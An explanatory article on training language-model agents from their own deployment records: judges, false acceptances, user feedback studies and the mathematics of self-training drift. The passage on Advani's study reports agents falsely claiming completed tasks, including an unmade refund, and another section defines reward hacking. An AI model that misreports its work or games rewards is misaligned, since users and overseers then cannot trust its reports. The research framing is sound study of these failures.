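# Learning from deployment: the missing training signal in language-model agents, and why training on all experience degrades them

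## What a deployed agent records and what learning from it requires

Learning from deployment means improving an AI model with the records of its own work after release. It is part of continual learning, an older effort to build systems that keep acquiring knowledge without losing what they already have. Researchers set out that goal in the 1990s, and several groups developed methods for deep neural networks in 2016 and 2017. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and reads the results. For such agents, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning as using interaction records and feedback to update the model's parameters, the lasting state stored outside the parameters, or both. Updating the stored state can be as simple as saving a note. Changing the parameters requires a training procedure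 and a learning signal, which is a label, reward or correction that marks which behaviour to make more or less likely.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a billing program that makes some invoices one cent too high. The agent reads two files, changes a rounding function and runs the program's 41 tests, which all pass. It reports that the bug is gone. The developer types "ok, now the export page".

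This is a rollout, the full record of one attempt by an agent: the request, its actions, the tool outputs and any user replies. The record doesn't show whether the agent did the job well. The 41 tests may not cover the invoices that went wrong. The developer could have replied "ok" after checking one of those invoices or just because they trusted the summary. If the new rounding makes other invoices a cent too low, somebody will find out at the end of the month, in an accounting system that the agent never sees.

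To learn from the rollout, the agent's maker needs a judge, which is a rule, model or person that decides whether the attempt was good enough to learn from. A lesson is a rollout, or part of one, that the judge accepts for training. Benchmarks usually come with an oracle, a judge that has access to the true outcome, for instance through hidden tests that cover the faulty invoices, but deployment rarely does. A judge that treats passing tests and an "ok" as proof of success will sometimes mistake a failed attempt for a success. This error is called a false acceptance, and it causes the model to train on the failure.

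### How training changes a model

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next piece of text. Ordinary use doesn't change them. An agent can still adapt within a session because it rereads the earlier messages each time it acts (in-context learning), but the next session starts with the same weights and none of those messages.

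Supervised fine-tuning is further training that makes a model more likely to reproduce given example outputs. It has no way to mark an example as bad, so whoever picks the examples must decide which outputs are good enough to learn from.

A policy gradient method, which is a form of reinforcement learning, lets the model act first and then raises or lowers the probability of what it did in proportion to a reward. In the simplest version the update is

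θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to action y in situation x, r for the reward and η for the step size. A positive r makes the action more probable, a negative r makes it less probable, and an r of zero changes nothing. Supervised fine-tuning on an agent's own rollout has the same form with r fixed at 1, so it makes the invoice fix more probable whether or not the fix worked. If the model finds a way to raise the measured reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted, the update makes that behavior more probable too. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

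Neither method has to change the whole model. A developer can keep the original model frozen and train an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The most common type is called LoRA. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an adapter on an agent's live rollouts and loads each new version into the running server.

Data are on-policy when they come from the same version of the model that is being trained. Data from any other source, including last week's version, are off-policy. The policy gradient formula assumes on-policy data, but existing records become slightly more outdated with every update. Fallah and colleagues compensate by weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under the new version of the model to its probability under the old one, and they limit how much that ratio can affect an update. Even with this correction, one of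 their algorithms benefited from reusing rollouts for up to 25 updates but became unstable in training at 50.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of existing abilities when new training overwrites the weights that supported them. It can happen because the same weights serve many tasks. Replay counters it by mixing earlier training examples into the new training. Self-distillation trains a model to match what it would output if it had extra information, such as a user's correction. Of the methods Fallah and colleagues compared, self-distillation caused the least forgetting.

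### Before release and after it

Before release, developers can give the model a copy of a software project, let it attempt the same task many times, reset everything between attempts, and take the reward from tests or a grader. GRPO, a popular policy gradient algorithm, uses a group of attempts at one task and credits each with the difference between its reward and the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each pass is credited with +0.75 and each failure with −0.25, before rescaling. In deployment, there is only one attempt in the group, so its reward always equals the average, the difference is zero, and GRPO has no training signal.

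Developers can simulate the computer's side of deployment well, but the user is harder to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who train a coding model at the software company Cursor, report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is the hardest part of the environment to model. They give this as a reason for wanting data from real use.

A model can learn from a single attempt per situation. Fallah and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a stream of 100 scenarios in which another model tried to talk it out of following its instructions, and used algorithms that can learn from one rollout at a time. The share of attacks that the model withstood rose from 27.2% to 75.2% with self-distillation, compared with 24.1% when the model only kept earlier examples in its context. As in deployment, the model got no second try, but a verifier scored every rollout, and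 a deployed agent gets no such score. Fallah and colleagues name a reward drawn entirely from signals in the environment as future work.

Without a score, nobody knows for many rollouts which behaviour training should strengthen. Training on everything avoids the question, but it may damage the model's existing abilities about as readily as it adds to them. If a failed rollout is mistakenly accepted, training on it teaches the model the failure and may also overwrite something useful.

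Practitioners run into the second part even in ordinary fine-tuning. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036, and Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra named a failure to solve continual learning as one possibility. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, discussed models that receive a steady run of small updates for one customer or task. According to 张's Chinese-language report of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation (training a model on its own outputs to imitate a teacher) both cause catastrophic forgetting after some hundreds of such updates. Reinforcement learning reportedly preserves general abilities better because it changes the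 weights very little, but for the same reason it can add only limited new knowledge. This is one practitioner's experience, but it suggests that methods that better preserve a model's existing abilities may also teach it less.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. A cure would still not determine which rollouts an agent should learn from.

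### What companies do at the end of 2026

Cursor is the best-documented case of a product that updates a model's weights from use on a short cycle. It releases new versions of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Engram, a start-up mentioned in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model has the knowledge of the company that a long-serving employee would have.

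More commonly, agents carry experience from one session to the next as text, such as a file of notes, a list of user preferences or instructions for a recurring task. Patel doubts that this can ever produce an agent that can do a whole job. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel compares it to a line of saxophone students who each play for one session, then write down advice for the next beginner. The analogy fits skills that are hard to describe better than it fits facts, since a note such as "invoices round down in this program" gives the next session most of what it needs.

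The largest laboratories do learn from what users do, but by training later models on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company trains on ChatGPT conversations and on tasks in Codex, its coding agent, unless users opt out. A separate Codex setting controls whether OpenAI trains on full environments. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation attached to that rating. OpenAI does not train by default on data from its business products or its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models.

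Anthropic makes a similar distinction between individual subscribers and commercial customers. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets individual subscribers choose whether their chats and their sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, may be used to improve Claude. The company keeps participants' data for five years. Customers on commercial terms are not covered by this choice. Anthropic's *Data policies* for Claude Code specify that the data are used to train "new models", a slower process than updating the agent a person is using. Most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026).

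These policies cover consent, but not how the laboratories obtain a learning signal from the data. OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in its training data, but does not explain how it distinguishes conversations worth imitating from ones that went wrong. By default, neither laboratory trains on rollouts from agents that work inside companies, which probably include many of the longest and most consequential ones.

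### The case for learning without end

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, think that releasing a model and then holding it fixed is a mistake in principle. They call this practice "train-then-fix" and trace it through the history of reinforcement learning, from the backgammon program TD-Gammon to AlphaGo, both of which stopped learning before they competed. The practice suited those systems because a board game does not change, but the world outside changes and is too large for any finite training phase to cover.

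Behdin and colleagues base their argument on a model of the environment as a function that takes the entire history of actions and observations, together with the next action, and returns the probabilities of what the agent will observe. Because histories only grow, no situation ever recurs exactly. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent can visit the same states repeatedly, and under its usual assumptions a best policy exists, so the agent can stop learning once it finds that policy. Behdin and colleagues combine their model with an earlier definition, under which a problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. Whether a problem meets this definition depends on what the agent can represent and reach. For example, a checkers program can stop learning once it has solved the game, but an agent whose best reachable policy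 always falls short of the ideal has reason to keep adjusting.

They name four ways in which a deployed agent's world changes, and a coding agent could encounter all of them. Its own edits change the project it will work on next, libraries and users' habits change independently of it, its owners revise what they want from it, and it keeps encountering unfamiliar code.

Behdin and colleagues cite practical evidence from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a system that matches drivers to riders and learns from the results as they come in. Lyft attributed more than $30 million in additional yearly revenue to the system. The paper also cites Cursor, which retrains its code-completion tool based on whether developers accept the suggestions. Behdin and colleagues also ran a small simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A fixed controller failed as friction built up,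 while one that kept learning continued to work.

One objection is that companies already adapt by retraining every few months. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a kind of learning rule, but reply that humans must decide the timing and direction of each update, and that performance declines between updates. A second objection, set out in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, is that weight updates may be unnecessary if models keep getting better at learning within a session. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite context can support the exploration and credit assignment that long deployment demands. A fixed model also has a safety advantage, because its makers can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as the world changes. That is a fair point about drift, but tests run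 before release still lose their value once the model has been updated.

Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that the largest limit of their thesis is that it covers only "measurable deployment", in which the agent continues to receive an evaluative reward. This reward is a number that reflects how well the agent did. "When reward is absent entirely, there is nothing to learn from," they write. Lyft can use completed rides as a reward, since a completed ride is close to what the company wants. A code-completion tool has a rougher reward, available within seconds and attached to a single suggestion. Behdin and colleagues count coding assistants among the systems that already receive usable feedback, because developers' acceptance rates can be measured. But an agent that repairs a billing program takes many actions and gets back one "ok", which shows only that the developer moved on. Most language-model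 agents are in this position. Training a second model to predict the missing reward might help, but Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence guarantees for such a model do not hold when no situation repeats.

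## What a rollout can and cannot reveal about success

A judge of deployed rollouts can use only the evidence they leave behind. In the billing example, that was 41 passing tests, the agent's own summary and the developer's "ok". Other rollouts end with a thumbs down, a repeated request or a user rewriting half of the agent's code. Sometimes the most informative evidence, such as a customer's complaint about an invoice, arrives weeks later and is never added to the record.

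### Tool outputs and tests

Almost every agent rollout contains tool outputs, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. But a passing test covers only the cases its author thought of, and many tasks, such as preparing a slide deck, have no tests.

Automatic checks also reject good work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected expert reviews of 1,302 rollouts by agents that operate websites and compared them with the official checks of five benchmarks. When a check accepted a rollout, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the checks accepted only 55.9% of the rollouts that the experts considered successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so an agent that named the park in a full sentence failed. When choosing which rollouts to learn from, rejecting a success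 is safer than accepting a failure, because it loses a good example without adding a bad one. But a check like this one would also fill the training data with terse answers.

### Ratings and replies

A thumbs up or down records how a user felt about an answer at the moment of clicking. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) notes that ordinary users may not want the burden of rating and that their ratings can be unreliable. A rating also usually doesn't show which part of the work was wrong.

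Pang and colleagues therefore looked for signals that users give without meaning to. They used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, sent between August 2022 and January 2023, along with the users' replies. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a message would produce it. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate messages at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

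The choice of signal affected how often the chatbot's messages were controversial or unfriendly. Selecting messages that were likely to get any reply raised the controversial share from 17% to 24.5% and the unfriendly share from 9% to 12.5%. Selecting for replies of at least 20 words also raised the unfriendly share to 12.5%, but left the controversial share at 17%. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot was provoking people into answering. When messages were selected for a joyful reply of at least five words, the controversial share fell to 8.5% and the unfriendly share to 6%. Paid raters still preferred the messages selected for long replies over the original chatbot's by 12 percentage points, so a comparison of overall quality would not have revealed the increase in unfriendliness.

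The content of a user's reply can be more informative than the fact that they replied. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) annotated 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with language models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. Of the 101 pieces of feedback, 37 repeated or rephrased a request, 24 asked for something missing from the answer, 31 told the model it was wrong and only 9 were positive. Of the 31 that told the model it was wrong, 18 also explained what to fix.

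The three researchers then used a language model to extract feedback from the whole collection, which gave them 173,859 examples. They trained three small models on 8,448 answers that users had received well. A human rater preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. This is evidence that the data are useful, but the original models had no training in conversation, so part of the gain may come from training on any chat answers. The extraction also made many errors. In the conversations with human labels, the language model marked 134 passages as feedback, only 58 of them correctly.

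*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case with WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. When an answer dissatisfied a user, Shi and colleagues kept it as a bad example, and GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote a better answer. This produced 20,281 pairs of answers, and models trained on them matched users' preferences better. Because some users prefer harmful content, GPT-4's instructions also required the better answer to be safe.

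How common feedback appears to be depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 random WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them, far above the 12.8% figure from the same collection. They follow Don-Yehiya and colleagues in counting a request for missing information as negative feedback. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which concerns users of coding agents, excludes requests for information or an explanation unless the user is doubting one of the agent's choices. Under that definition, "why did you round down?" counts only if it is a complaint rather than curiosity, which depends on what the agent had just done.

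A user's silence is even harder to interpret. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an earlier annotation of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, which found 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 pieces of feedback. A judge that treated every answer without a complaint as a success would have accepted most of those errors. Polite words can also mislead a judge. Many people write "thanks" to end a conversation, and one user in Liu and colleagues' data wrote "Good answer" before asking the model to continue from step 17. A judge looking for praise could take either message as proof that the job was finished.

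### Training on praise and complaints

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether replies can serve as a learning signal. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. In both collections, most messages from the third turn onwards contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The LMSYS figures probably overstate how common feedback is, because the team reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback.

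They next asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the feedback automatically. With a new prompt that included worked examples, it found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Its overall accuracy at telling feedback from no feedback was 41.6%, compared with 31.5% for the older prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. About two-thirds of the messages contained feedback, so answering "feedback" every time would have been more accurate. On an easier version of the task, which used short excerpts instead of whole conversations, the new prompt reached 81.1%, so much of the difficulty seems to be finding feedback in a long record.

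Praise was a doubtful guide to success even when it was correctly labelled. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 user requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each collection, and scored them for toxicity with an automatic tool. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for complying with improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Training on praised answers would therefore reward some of the behaviour that safety training is meant to prevent. Complaints rarely came from users annoyed by a refusal, since fewer than 3% of answers in any group were refusals.

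Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints and asked whether their content helps. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o mini wrote a new answer either from the original request alone or after also reading the old answer and the complaint. As a control, it also rewrote answers to random requests. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. They also tried KTO, a method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely without using the content of the feedback.

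The models answered the 80 short questions in MT-Bench and 500 questions from WildBench, which are harder and about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers, and higher scores are better.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: praise and complaints, KTO | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
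| LMSYS: random requests, new answers | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: criticised answers, rewritten without the complaint | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: criticised answers, rewritten with the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: praise and complaints, KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat: random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat: criticised answers, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
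| WildChat: criticised answers, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best score in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it was worse than training on random requests in all four, and statistical tests suggest this is unlikely to be due to chance. Vicuna fell below its original score of 26.0. Most of the large gains in the table come from imitating a stronger model, since answers to random requests produced them too.

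Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions are already clear and complete, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the questions less closely. Another possible explanation is that the rewritten answers include details that came only from the user's complaint. If a user asks for a plot and then complains about a missing axis label, the rewritten answer includes a label that the user didn't request in the first message. Fine-tuning on that answer teaches the model to add details that another user may not want.

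Users want different things, which is a problem for any training on pooled feedback. Liu and colleagues give the example that some people favour detailed explanations and others favour short ones. When Shi and colleagues gave human annotators a checklist of what a user wanted and asked them to compare two answers, the annotators agreed only 63% of the time. A single set of weights can serve both kinds of user only if something in the conversation indicates which kind is present.

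### What users do with the work

What a user does with an agent's work, whether keeping, editing or discarding it, reveals more about its success than a reply of "ok". *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in the developers' commits, the saved versions of a project. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work on 50.2% of their prompts.

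A language model that rated whole sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100, and human ratings in a sample of 100 were similar, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of the work failed. Developers often correct an agent several times before they are happy with the result. The most common kind of user in the data had a stable goal and criticised details, and a more relaxed user might have accepted the same code without comment.

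Users may also accept an agent's code without checking it. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, users kept 65% of its output, compared with 55.9% where they wrote code together. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's code may have suited the task better in those sessions, or users may have examined it less. Results from an automatic security scanner favour the second explanation. The scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything and 0.15 in the shared ones. The projects may differ in other ways, but a judge that relied on acceptance would treat a larger share of the less secure code as worth learning from.

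Whether users return or repeat a request is also an ambiguous sign of success. If a user repeats a request straight away, the first attempt probably failed, but a user who makes the same request every Monday may be satisfied with the weekly report they get. A user who never returns may have finished the job or given up, and many abandoned attempts may not enter the data. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a further 10% of sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, their average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9.

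### The agent's own verdict

Agents usually end by stating whether they finished, but these statements are least reliable in the cases that matter most for training. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service rollouts from eight model families, in which a program had checked the final state of the database. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures they reported that they had completed the task. One agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either.

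A customer who reads that message has no reason to complain until the refund fails to appear. The rate of false claims seems to depend on whether the user can check them. Agents made false claims in 45% to 48% of failures on airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the database, but in 3% of failures on telecom support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the device. Only the telecom tasks let customers check, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

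False claims of success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani also studied coding agents that operate everyday apps and report their status in a database field. The agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed rollouts that had such a report. In many of these, the agent had repeatedly read information without changing anything, so the tool outputs sometimes contain evidence against the agent's claim.

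### Other models as judges

Since people can't review millions of rollouts, developers often use a language model as the judge. It can give a verdict on every rollout, including those with no tests and no user reply. In 2025, Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on web-agent rollouts. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the rollouts each judge accepted were failures. One agent was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It found the cereal and stopped without buying it, but a judge wrote that it had made the purchase.

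Judges have improved since. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 rollouts of agents that use computers and phones, each labelled by three people. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of the rollouts correctly, recognising 88.9% of failures and 91.1% of successes. Since 57% of the benchmark's rollouts are failures, about one in seven of those it accepts is still a failure. On 284 especially difficult rollouts, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, no better than rejecting everything, and half of those it accepted would be failures. Newer models may do better, but the kinds of error are informative.

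The most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which accounted for two-thirds of all mistakes. Across the 27 judges, false acceptances were three times as frequent as false rejections. Sun and colleagues traced this to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account, which makes a judge likely to accept a false claim that the task is finished. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas showing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

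Asking a judge again doesn't fix this. Running the same judge twice on the same rollout, with some randomness allowed, changed 6% to 9% of the verdicts. A majority vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, because they tended to make the same mistakes. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the rollouts, but it is difficult to know which one.

Advani found much weaker results when five judge models tried to distinguish false claims of success from real successes. None could do so reliably, even with the full task specification, and the best scored less than 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These judges were older, and the comparison left out failures that the agent had admitted, which are easier to recognise. A simple word-based classifier trained on known outcomes scored 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of rollouts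 for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge caught 13%. But the classifier's advantage shrinks in an unfamiliar domain, and training it requires outcome labels, which deployment lacks.

A judge can do better if it inspects the result directly. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools for searching the web, querying databases and opening the documents that an agent had edited. DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of successes found, rose from 64.5 to 77.3 out of 100, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 59.0 to 72.4. For the database and document tasks, *AJ-Bench* recreated the state in which the agent had left the computer. A company can do this only if it saved enough to rebuild that state, and the user's project may have changed by the time the judge looks.

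Human labels, the standard for all these measurements, contain mistakes too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 rollouts labelled successful in AgentRewardBench and rejected 8. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it chose one showing a mobile screenshot. Some apparent errors by model judges may therefore be errors in the labels.

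### Outcomes that arrive later

Later outcomes, such as next month's invoices, come closest to what the user wanted, but they rarely reach the agent's maker. Even then, the maker has to match each outcome to one rollout among thousands. The delay also makes the data off-policy, because at Cursor's fastest pace more than 140 newer versions of the model could appear within a month.

For code, a project's history provides a partial record of success, because researchers can measure how long an agent's lines survive. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the conclusion depends on how researchers measure survival. A developer might delete a line because it was faulty or because the company dropped the feature, and a bad line can survive for years in a part of the program that nobody uses.

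### Which step deserves the credit

Suppose the agent took 30 actions to fix the invoices, and they turn out to be right. It may have read the correct file early, wasted ten steps on a wrong idea and deleted a log that somebody needed. In the simplest policy gradient method, rewarding the whole rollout makes all 30 actions more likely, including the deletion. Working out how much each action contributed is the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as rollouts get longer, because a single "ok" covers more decisions.

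Judging a rollout only by its outcome can hide serious faults. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the apparent successes on a customer-service benchmark broke procedural rules, for example by skipping a required check. Training on a rollout that skips a check teaches the agent to skip it too.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested what a judge misses when it sees only the request and the final reply. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct rollouts from a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the judge's input was the same for the faulty rollout as for the correct one. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct rollouts equally often, so it had not detected any of the faults. When told to check every step, the same model found all the faults of these types and flagged none of 100 correct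 rollouts.

That is a strong result for checking steps, but a simulated support desk has clear rules about what each step should be. Lù and colleagues asked judges whether agents working on real websites had done anything unnecessary that could cause side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini said yes, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, automatic verifiers agreed less with human labels about the process than about the outcome in all three settings. The paper attributes this to process judgments being more subjective.

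User feedback raises the same difficulty, because a complaint doesn't always concern the latest action. "The totals are wrong again" may refer to a change from an hour ago. Liu and colleagues assumed that each complaint was about the model's most recent answer, and list this as a limitation.

### What another action would have achieved

Even a perfect verdict on every step would not show whether the agent could have done better. A developer may be happy with a fix that took the agent 40 minutes when changing one line would have been enough. An agent may also make the best choices available and still fail because a website was down. To judge the agent's choices, we need to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Repeated attempts at the same task would help to estimate this, but deployment rarely allows them.

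Research on chat data fills the gap with invented alternatives. In the answer pairs from Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the "better" answer afterwards, and the user never saw it. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, which is trained to score answers, to compare rewrites that used the user's complaint with rewrites that ignored it. Even when the complaint was included in the reward model's input, the model scored the rewrite that used the complaint higher in only 48% of the LMSYS cases and 44% of the WildChat cases. An alternative that addresses a user's complaint is therefore not necessarily better.

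For coding agents, *SWE-WhatIf* uses recorded sessions to simulate how real users would respond. A simulated developer could react to a fix the agent never tried, which would supply some of the missing comparisons. But if the recorded developer overlooked a mistake, a faithful simulation of that developer would overlook it too.

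## What happens when a model trains on all its own rollouts

Since judges make so many mistakes, a developer might prefer to skip the judge and train the agent on every rollout. With supervised fine-tuning, each update raises the probability of something the agent did. But the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so they can't all rise at once, and on average the updates cancel out.

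### Why the updates cancel

With the reward fixed at 1, each update moves the weights along ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes output y more probable. The average update weights each of these directions by how often the model produces that output:

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇ π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for any weights. *KL for a KL* (2026) derives this identity for a single token, the small unit of text a language model produces at each step, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves it for whole sequences of actions. Tool outputs don't affect the result, because their probabilities don't depend on the model's weights.

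Suppose the billing agent finds a working fix with probability 0.25, and a single adjustable number, the log-odds of success, controls this probability. Training on a success raises the log-odds by 0.75 times the step size, and training on a failure lowers them by 0.25 times the step size. Failures are three times as common, so the average change is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0. A single rollout still moves the model, but the next ones tend to move it back.

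Training on a model's own outputs moves it in a consistent direction only if something else supplies that direction. A judge can do so by selecting some rollouts or giving them more weight. The direction can also come from chance when the sample is small, or from a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the way its outputs were sampled.

### How a judge gives training a direction

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, and a judge accepts a share a of its successes and a share b of its failures. If training makes the agent reproduce the accepted attempts exactly as often as they occur among the lessons, its new success rate is

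p′ = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

This is simply the share of successes among the lessons. The effect is easier to see in the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (a / b) · p / (1 − p)

So each round of training multiplies the odds of success by a/b. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) analyses the more general case where each sampled output has a reward. The gradient for an output is its original probability times its reward, minus its current probability times the average reward. Training converges when these two terms are equal, and if the reward is the judge's acceptance rate, the result is the formula above. If every output has the same reward, the gradient is zero from the start.

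An agent that starts with a 25% success rate would develop as follows under three judges whose acceptance rates stay constant:

| Judge accepts | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures equally often (a = b) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% of successes, 20% of failures | 25% | 57% | 84% | 96% |
| 10% of successes, 30% of failures | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |

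In the second row, 43% of the first round's lessons are failures, but the agent improves because 75% of its attempts failed before. The first few rounds help as long as the judge accepts successes at a higher rate than failures, even if it is inaccurate. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a judge like the one in the third row, which accepted failed airline tasks more often than successful ones because it relied on the thanks of customers who couldn't see the outcome.

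The formula depends only on the ratio of a to b. A judge that accepts 8% of successes and 2% of failures has the same average effect as one that accepts 80% and 20%, but it keeps a tenth as many lessons, so the result is much less predictable.

### Drift in small samples

Even with an unbiased judge or no judge, the agent's behaviour changes by chance. If an agent with success rate p trains on n of its attempts and reproduces them exactly, its new success rate is the fraction of those attempts that succeeded. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that this is the same process as genetic drift, in which a small population loses gene variants by chance. The new success rate averages p but varies between training runs, with variance p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.25 and n = 30, the standard deviation is about 8 percentage points after one round.

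The quantity p(1 − p) also measures the variety of the agent's behaviour. It is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and zero when the agent always does the same thing. Its expected value after one round is

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − (p² + p(1 − p)/n) = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n)

Each round therefore removes a fraction 1/n of the expected variety. With 30 attempts a night, about (29/30)³⁰ ≈ 36% is left after 30 nights. If many copies of the agent went through this process separately, their average success rate would stay at 25%, but each copy would drift towards always succeeding or always failing, with a quarter of them ending up at constant success.

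Rare behaviours disappear first. If the agent checks a customer's actual invoice in 2% of its attempts, there is a 55% chance that a batch of 30 contains no example. In the simple model, the agent then never checks an invoice again. A strict judge makes this loss more likely. The judge in the table's second row accepts about ten of the first 30 attempts, so n is ten rather than 30.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, extends the model to any number of behaviours and defines diversity as the probability that two random samples differ. Each round multiplies diversity by the same factor, 1 − 1/n, and Gilestro's simulations match the formula to within 0.5%.

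### Where real training departs from the model

In the model, the agent reproduces its lessons exactly, every lesson is sampled from the current version's own probabilities, the judge's acceptance rates never change, and there is only one kind of task. Real training violates all of these assumptions to some degree.

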